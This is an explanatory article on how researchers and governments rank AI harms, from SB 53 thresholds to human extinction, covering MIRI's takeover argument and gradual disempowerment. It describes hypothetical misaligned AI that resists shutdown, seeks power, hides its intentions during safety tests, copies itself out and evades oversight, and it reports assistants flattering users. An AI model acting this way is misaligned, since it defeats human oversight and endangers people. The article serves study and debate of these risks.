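# Is human extinction the worst realistic outcome of advanced AI? How experts rank AI harms by severity

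## What "worst" and "realistic" mean when AI harms are compared

Researchers, companies and governments have described harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that range from biased hiring software to human extinction, and they disagree about which is the worst realistic outcome. Some of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become and whether its developers can control it. Much of the rest comes from different uses of "worst" and "realistic". "Worst" can refer to how severe an outcome would be if it happened, or to its severity and probability taken together. "Realistic" can mean anything from "physically possible" to "likely enough that a government should prepare for it".

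Seven outcomes dominate the debate. Human extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but permanently unable to control their collective future. Either could follow from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from people. Those systems would be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. Lasting tyranny can arise even with perfectly obedient AI, if a government or a small group uses it to watch and police everyone else until lock-in, the point at which nobody can change the political order any more. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far greater than any in history, whether the victims are people, animals or AI systems capable of feeling.

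The other three are closer to events that already happen. In mass-casualty misuse, people deliberately use AI to kill many others, for instance by designing a pathogen. Economic disruption covers lost jobs and widening inequality. In erosion of trust, people slowly lose their ability to tell what is true and their confidence in institutions and one another.

### Existential risk covers more than extinction

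Much of the vocabulary for the most severe outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He used the first two to sort risks into a grid, where scope is personal, local or global and intensity is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for those that are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

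Bostrom's "terminal" harms include some that the victims survive, such as a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement of a people. An existential catastrophe is therefore any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and extinction is one kind. Of Bostrom's four categories, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. He included badly programmed superintelligence among them, giving the example of a machine that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never develops into the more advanced, "posthuman" form that Bostrom hoped for. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a gradual and irreversible drift in which the things people value disappear almost entirely.

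Under this definition, whether a harm counts as existential depends mostly on whether it is permanent. Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade extremely horrible but classed it as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended, even if it treated people no worse in any given year.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which need not be human. The Alignment Forum's entry *existential risk* quotes the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, as saying that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species. If AI systems drove humans extinct and then built a flourishing civilization of their own, one could still argue about whether that was an existential catastrophe on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition.

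The other ambiguity, whether "existential risk" means only extinction, matters more in practice. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, pointed out that many writers use the term that way. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the broad definition but then uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk, which is reasonable in a review about what could kill everyone. But two experts may give different probabilities for "existential risk from AI" only because one includes a permanent dictatorship and the other doesn't.

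### Three rules for picking a worst realistic outcome

The simplest rule is to pick the most severe outcome that is possible at all, however improbable. "Possible" here depends on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since shown that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because nobody could then rule the outcome out. Under this rule, extinction is a strong candidate for the worst outcome, and the only other serious candidates are vast suffering and a permanent dystopia. But the rule also includes every other outcome that nobody can rule out, so it does not separate realistic outcomes from merely possible ones. Bostrom's own list of possible "bangs", for example, includes the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

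A more common approach in risk management is to rank outcomes by expected harm, which is severity multiplied by probability. ISO 31000, the international standard for the field, recommends something close to this, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note in introducing their survey of AI experts. The arithmetic is easy to try with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone uses AI to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is

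0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000.

Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so at a probability of 1 in 40,000 its expected death toll would equal the attack's 200,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that has to rank it above the attack by expected deaths, even if they think the attack is thousands of times more probable.

The expected-harm rule stops people from ignoring a disaster because it is unlikely. But it can make the whole ranking depend on whether a probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. The rule also needs a common unit of harm. Counting deaths works for pandemics and wars, but not for harms that might kill few people or none, such as a stable tyranny or a society's loss of trust in elections.

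Emergency planners use a third standard, the reasonable worst case, which is the worst version of an event that is still plausible enough to prepare for. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment, the department responsible for each risk consults experts and writes a scenario for the worst plausible form of that risk, after discounting highly unlikely variations. The scenario is not a forecast of what will probably happen. It must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, according to a government method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Without a single standard, the paper explains, planners might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

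The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will occur at least once within five years, or within two years if the risk is malicious, such as a terrorist attack. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combines these into a single impact score. Experts inside and outside government challenge the results. The final likelihood and impact scores place the risk on a five-by-five matrix. In the latest edition, for example, a future pandemic has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. This scenario assumes symptomatic infection in up to half the population, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

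AI has no separate entry on that matrix because the guide lists its evolving impact as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks weaken security or prosperity over many years, and the government assesses them separately because scoring by probability and impact works less well for them. The main register does include AI indirectly, where it makes an acute event such as a cyber attack faster or easier to launch.

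Someone could still apply the method to AI harms. Because it requires evidence and precedent, it would favor misuse and accidents over extinction, which has no precedent among humans. That may be sensible for a planner with a limited budget, but the top band for fatalities starts above 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everyone would get the same score for deaths. The result also depends on how one divides up the risks. If "AI" is a single risk, extinction looks like one of the highly unlikely variations that planners discount, but it could be the worst plausible form of a separate risk called "loss of control over AI". The register's method chapter sets no numerical cut-off for "highly unlikely", and the matrix has a column for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance.

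### Time horizon, who counts, and reversibility

All three rules leave further choices open, and the time horizon is the easiest to overlook. A five-year window favors harms that are already under way, while one that runs to the end of the century leaves more time for outcomes that depend on systems nobody has built yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, assuming rapid progress, rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. An expert can therefore consistently name cyberattacks as the worst risk of the next five years and extinction as the worst risk of the century.

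The comparison also depends on whose losses count. If only people now alive count, the loss from extinction is about eight billion lives. If the people who would otherwise have lived later count too, the loss may be enormously larger, though philosophers dispute how much weight to give them. If animals and AI systems also count, a future full of suffering minds might be worse than a future with no minds at all. Practical risk scales tend to count fewer of these losses. The British register mainly scores domestic impacts, even for events that happen abroad. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used had ten areas of harm, none of which directly covered animals or AI systems. Their experts rated the risk to AI welfare by adapting the column for human and civil rights, but they found this difficult, and some explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgment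 of the risk's importance.

Harms also differ in whether they can be stopped or undone. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, built a scale for events in which people lose control of an AI system. It measures severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to halt the harmful process it has started. The mildest of the scale's three zones, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

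To place real examples on the scale, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, which served as a stand-in for both axes. They converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Damage of $1 scores 0, and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points, and is adapted from a US assessment of national-level emergencies. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure, and even the least costly caused $30 billion in damage.

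Separating severity from persistence improves on a single measure of badness, because a blackout can be immense and over within a week. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so every scenario falls on the graph's diagonal and none shows a harm that is moderate but permanent. They also left out human disempowerment, the outcome for which persistence matters most, because they considered it too uncertain. Persistence is also not quite the same as irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. Halting an engineered epidemic within a month, for example, would not bring back the people it had already killed.

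### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Harms called "catastrophic" differ in scale by more than any of these. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has one of the lowest thresholds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

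Other definitions have much higher thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political and social order, as examples of catastrophic harm. The table lists the main thresholds in order. Its last column shows how many times more deaths each one requires than the one above it, assuming a world population of eight billion.

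| Threshold | Deaths | Or damage of | Increase in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | more than 50 (serious injuries also count) | more than $1 billion | – |
| Major harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 | $100 billion | none |
| Top impact score, UK government | more than 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds | 20 times |
| "Catastrophic" harm, Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | 1,000 times |
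| Global catastrophe as Bostrom and Ćirković proposed it, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh | 10 million | $10 trillion | 10 times |
| Global catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute | more than 10% of humanity within five years (about 800 million) | – | 80 times |
| Human extinction | everyone (about 8 billion) | – | 10 times |

The number of deaths grows from top to bottom by a factor of 160 million, or a little over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). More than four of those orders of magnitude lie between 50 deaths and a million, and about three lie between a million deaths and a tenth of humanity.

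The money column makes the definitions even harder to compare. Each definition that pairs deaths with dollars implies an exchange rate between them. The rate is about $20 million per casualty in SB 53, $2 billion per death in the forecasters' major harm event, and $100,000 per death in the scale used in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. Meeting either threshold is enough, so on that last scale a software failure that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, even though the threshold for deaths is a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. They list authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths but suggest that it might belong closer to 100 million.

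In the rest of this discussion, "global catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction would kill up to ten times as many people, but it is harder to cause than that ratio suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, by the estimates he cites, so it did not reach even the 10% threshold.

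## The case that extinction is the worst realistic outcome

Most people who rank extinction first expect it to follow from an AI takeover. The best-known version of their argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. If anyone builds it with anything like current methods, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book). MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025, is a shorter version of the argument.

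### From more capable machines to extinction

The argument begins with the claim that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. Computers also have physical advantages over brains. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Developers can enlarge an AI system by adding chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each improvement could speed up the next.

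MIRI expects such systems to pursue goals, in a sense that does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish has no emotions, but it finds a way around whatever its opponent does and keeps playing to win. Any system that can finish a long and difficult project must similarly keep working toward one result as circumstances change. AI companies are training their models to do this because it makes the models more useful.

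On this view, developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, rather than writing a goal into the program, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher replying to a critic of the book, quotes an example from its online supplement in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but a far more capable AI might satisfy them in ways that don't involve painting barns.

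The argument's main analogy is natural selection, which favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes and yet produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, examine the results and devise new tests. Harms agrees that this is a real advantage but doubts that developers will use it well enough. Our ancestors never encountered condoms while they were evolving, and developers likewise can't easily train an AI to handle technologies that nobody has invented yet. The analogy shows that strong selection for one thing can produce creatures that pursue another, but not how often that happens when people are watching for it.

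A wrong goal would be a minor problem if the AI let people correct it, but the AI may have reason to resist. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the AI off or replaces its goal, and if it controls more money, energy and equipment. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is central to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It implies that a misaligned AI could seek power over people without fearing death or wishing them harm.

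MIRI's researchers then argue that people could not stop it. They imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed, as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In one week, these scientists would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI admits that physical experiments would not speed up as much, though it expects careful planning and simulations to reduce the need for them. It also expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could win.

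Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and covers the Earth with power plants. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book appeared, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of starting the pandemic. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI this advanced. He adds that intelligence is not the same as power, since a real Sable might face tighter security, constant monitoring by other AI systems, and billions of people and AI agents with reasons to resist.

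So far the argument leads only to a takeover, which people could survive. Extinction requires the further claim that nothing the AI is trying to achieve depends on keeping people alive. MIRI gives three reasons why the AI might kill them. The AI could use the air, water, food and sunlight that people need for something else. It could kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Or it could expand its machinery so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

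In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might not leave people as they are even if it valued something they provide. Their example is an imaginary AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had unusual standards by which humans ranked highly, it could breed more symmetrical humans and keep them in something like a factory farm.

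Some optimists appeal instead to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a superior producer gains from trading with an inferior one. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party has more to gain from overpowering the weaker one, and notes that people did not keep "trading" with horses after inventing the car. The supplement's other central point, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, is that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The argument also depends on this point, because an AI that cared slightly about people might take over and leave them alive.

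### Why MIRI calls extinction both the worst outcome and a realistic one

MIRI's researchers also worry about other AI disasters. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in alongside loss of control. They consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and extinction its likely result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that economic upheaval, war, biological attacks and police states might be unprecedented catastrophes but that "humanity can probably survive them", whereas a takeover would be permanent and would plausibly kill everyone. This is a good reason to rank extinction above a war or a pandemic, but a weaker one to rank it above a police state, which people might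 survive but never escape.

They consider the outcome realistic because companies are trying to build the technology that would cause it. Barnett and Scher point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are explicitly aiming for AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and that success would be very profitable. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term, which makes it the result they expect in that case rather than just a reasonable worst case. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt advanced AI development everywhere, which they think could avert the disaster if used.

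MIRI also argues that developers may not get a second attempt. Engineers usually make technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. With superintelligence, MIRI argues, developers could safety-test only systems that are too weak to take over or have no real opportunity to do so. A misaligned AI that recognized its situation would behave well in those tests, so good results would be little evidence of how it would behave once it could take over. The developers would have to get its goals right on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

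Kraus questions whether the break between safe and dangerous systems would be so clean. If capabilities rose gradually, each generation of AI could help developers test and align the next. Smaller disasters might also alert the world in time. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about such warnings in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares expects few of them, because he thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that governments would learn from one, and cites the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning that he expected them to waste. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, the reaction could include research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centers.

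### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Concern about extinction extends well beyond MIRI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI. The statement includes no estimate of how likely extinction is, so people with very different estimates could sign it. It also doesn't rank extinction above every other outcome of AI.

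Several signatories have since given numbers. Hinton has said that 10% is a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. In 2023 Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", according to Scher and colleagues, who also report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Only Hinton's 10% is clearly a probability of extinction. The other estimates could include disasters with survivors, so they are better evidence that the danger is serious than that extinction is its most likely form.

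In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

### Four ways the argument could fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four main "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. In two of these the first premise is false, and in the other two the second is. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population collapses for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Their probabilities of destruction therefore cover more than extinction.

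In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Perhaps larger language models will never learn to plan well, or developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such barriers might delay progress for decades but would have to last for millennia to keep humanity safe. The barriers would also have to stop AI well short of superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems that controlled the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

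In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans AI research. The people in charge would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, decide that the danger outweighs the benefits, and cooperate even though each of them would gain by cheating. An accident might persuade them, as the Three Mile Island meltdown helped turn the United States against new nuclear plants. But no accident has influenced a technology for as long as a thousand years. Safety research could also make a ban less likely by preventing small AI accidents.

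*Alignment* means that powerful AI arrives but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. The AI need not be kind. It could care only about obscure mathematics, as long as it could pursue that without competing with people. Yudkowsky and Soares think indifference is deadly because an indifferent AI would still want people's resources, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem for the scenario. They add that harmless indifference might not last, because a company whose AI left for space and ignored people would go back to trying to build one it could use.

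The last story, *oversight*, requires people to detect and disable every AI that would otherwise destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep this up, because monitoring, regulation and shutdown switches all fail occasionally and small risks accumulate. A constant 0.1% chance of destruction each year, for example, adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities would probably still outpace them at times.

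Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier stories have failed. The table gives their calculations for five imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance each person gives each story of succeeding.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
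|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

To bring the total risk below 1%, someone who trusts all four stories equally must give each at least a 68% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that dismissing the danger requires unreasonable confidence. But the table doesn't establish which row is right, and its highest result is more than 6,000 times its lowest.

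### Does multiplying the steps make extinction unlikely?

Many critics use the same arithmetic to argue that extinction is improbable. If it requires several uncertain things to happen in a row, multiplying their probabilities soon gives a small number. A philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, and whose figures Harms quotes, names five things that could prevent disaster:

- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
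- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe;
- a 70% chance that other alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the dangerous AI down;
- a 20% chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity.

Each figure assumes that the previous items on the list have failed. The chance that all five fail is

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026,

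or 2.6%. This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. The blogger separately gives a probability of about 8% to catastrophe through human misuse of AI.

Even the blogger calls a 2.6% risk insane. If all of that risk were a risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 200 million, more than from a pandemic certain to kill 100 million people. Such a low estimate therefore counts against MIRI's confidence, but it is not by itself a reason to rank extinction below other AI disasters.

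MIRI's researchers have long replied that multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the nomination look about 2% likely. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Whatever had carried Trump through the early stages was likely to help in the later ones. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely revise their later estimates enough to reflect this. They also overlook other possible routes to the same result and hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%.

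That hesitation means a longer list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Soares points out that *n* steps at around 50% each give a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He suspected this had happened in Carlsmith's report, which split the argument into six premises and arrived at a risk of about 5% by 2070. When Carlsmith condensed the argument into three steps, Soares gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Soares also showed that the method can make survival look unlikely. If survival requires enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the total chance of survival is 22.5%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% in the survival-stories table is open to the same criticism, since it is 1 in 2⁴.

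Harms finds these problems in the 2.6% estimate even though the blogger tried to make each figure conditional on the others. Several of the other alignment methods expected to work, such as further training with human feedback, are versions of the training that has already failed at that point in the list. If ordinary training failed because alignment is very hard, the other methods would probably struggle too. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 30% raises the estimate to 6%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also falls from 60% to 30%, the estimate is nearly 11%. Harms adds that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as one rogue AI holding humanity hostage while most AI systems remain safe.

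The reply has limits. One surprising election does not prove that multiplying steps is a bad method, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics Yudkowsky had criticized, asked for more evidence of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. Carlsmith answered Soares that some arguments do need many separate things to go right, and that the skill lies in choosing steps that match how the events depend on one another. He has since raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists so many alternative routes to an event that it looks almost certain.

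Showing that 2.6% is too low would not establish MIRI's figure of over 90%. A chain of five steps reaches 90% only if the steps have an average probability of about 98%, each given the ones before it. The steps could be that likely if a single fact, such as the extreme difficulty of alignment, settles most of them, but the conclusion would then depend heavily on that fact. Harms says his pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them. He thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares just from reading their book is making a mistake.

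## The case that surviving could be as bad as extinction, or worse

MIRI's researchers rank extinction above wars and pandemics partly because humanity could recover from those. But people might survive an AI disaster and never recover. They could slowly lose their influence over economies and governments without anyone planning it. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power and keep it. Or AI could help cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. These outcomes have different causes and are supported by different evidence, so it is consistent to take one seriously and dismiss another.

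### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that human control could end even if no AI system tried to seize power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs living people to pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will lose much less by neglecting people than they do now.

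People would first lose their wages and then their influence over the economy. AI systems would take over decisions about hiring, buying and investing because they could decide faster and better than people. A company that required human approval for each decision would lose business to one that didn't.

Governments would also change, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has little incentive to represent them. This already happens to a lesser degree in some oil-rich countries, where rulers who live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Politicians might still hold office and sign laws, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and do most of the government's work. Officials might come to see human judgment as a source of delay and error.

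Belief systems that left their followers unable to feed themselves or raise children have tended to die out with them. AI could remove this safeguard by producing the books, videos and conversation that keep an ideology going, whether or not its human followers do well. It could also learn which psychological weaknesses keep people watching.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People whose labor nobody needs can't pressure a government by striking. A government with advanced AI can influence what its citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organize. People used to AI making decisions may see little reason to object when it makes more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Every system could do what its owner wanted while the economy as a whole stopped serving most people. They add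 that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

It is less clear how bad the result would be. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food, and an economy that no longer served them might divert these resources to other uses. In a milder outcome, people might live comfortably while AI ran things for them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose their destination without flying the plane. Comfortable dependence could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if it permanently prevented humanity from reaching most of its potential. But many people would prefer it to a pandemic, let alone extinction.

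### Who would own the machines?

The main objection is that some people would still own everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the idea, accepts that wages would disappear but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could add more systems so quickly that their pay might fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners would also remain the main customers for culture, so producers would still have to offer what people wanted.

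Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so this scenario looks bad for everyone else. But the critic argues that it describes a concentration of power among people, which is different from all of humanity losing power. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. After a couple of days' thought, the critic guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

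Defenders of the scenario reply that an AI could be aligned in the usual sense, meaning it does what its developer wants and approves of, yet not protect anyone else's interests. For example, it might tell citizens that their government needs major reform but decline to help them bring it about. Ownership also protects people less than it seems to, because a shareholder's claim on a factory has value only while a state enforces it, and the state is one of the institutions that might stop serving people.

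The critic also builds a stronger version of the scenario, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival countries. Their systems don't seek power but are not entirely truthful. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Anyone who refuses to use these systems falls behind, so the cautious control less and less of the economy. Others adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing, perhaps deciding that an AI has every right to spend resources on something worthless if it wants to.

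This version requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which the critic doubts. By then, developers would have millions of fast AI researchers working on alignment, who would probably fix the remaining problems if they were fairly trustworthy. If they were untrustworthy enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems seeking power.

### Would people let it happen?

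In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher and sociologist Jedlička (2026) makes a different complaint, that in gradual scenarios every change makes the next one worse and hardly anyone fights back. Real societies notice what is happening and respond, sometimes in advance. For example, customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail even if its finances were sound. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to similarly cause political movements and conflicts that could slow, redirect or reverse its spread.

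This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show how the conflict would end. People have the most leverage while the economy still needs them, so early resistance has the best chance of working. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this leverage to shrink. Jedlička's examples from the history of technology, such as the development of nuclear weapons, also come from periods when governments needed many human workers and soldiers.

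People can resist early only if they notice the problem early. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about this, because a slow process gives everyone time to study it and respond, with AI's help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic, warning that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people had given up their authority. It calls for more research to formally define gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Without a formal definition, researchers will struggle to tell harmful displacement of people from useful assistance, or to say how far the process has gone.

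The best measurements so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude emphatically endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write dozens of romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

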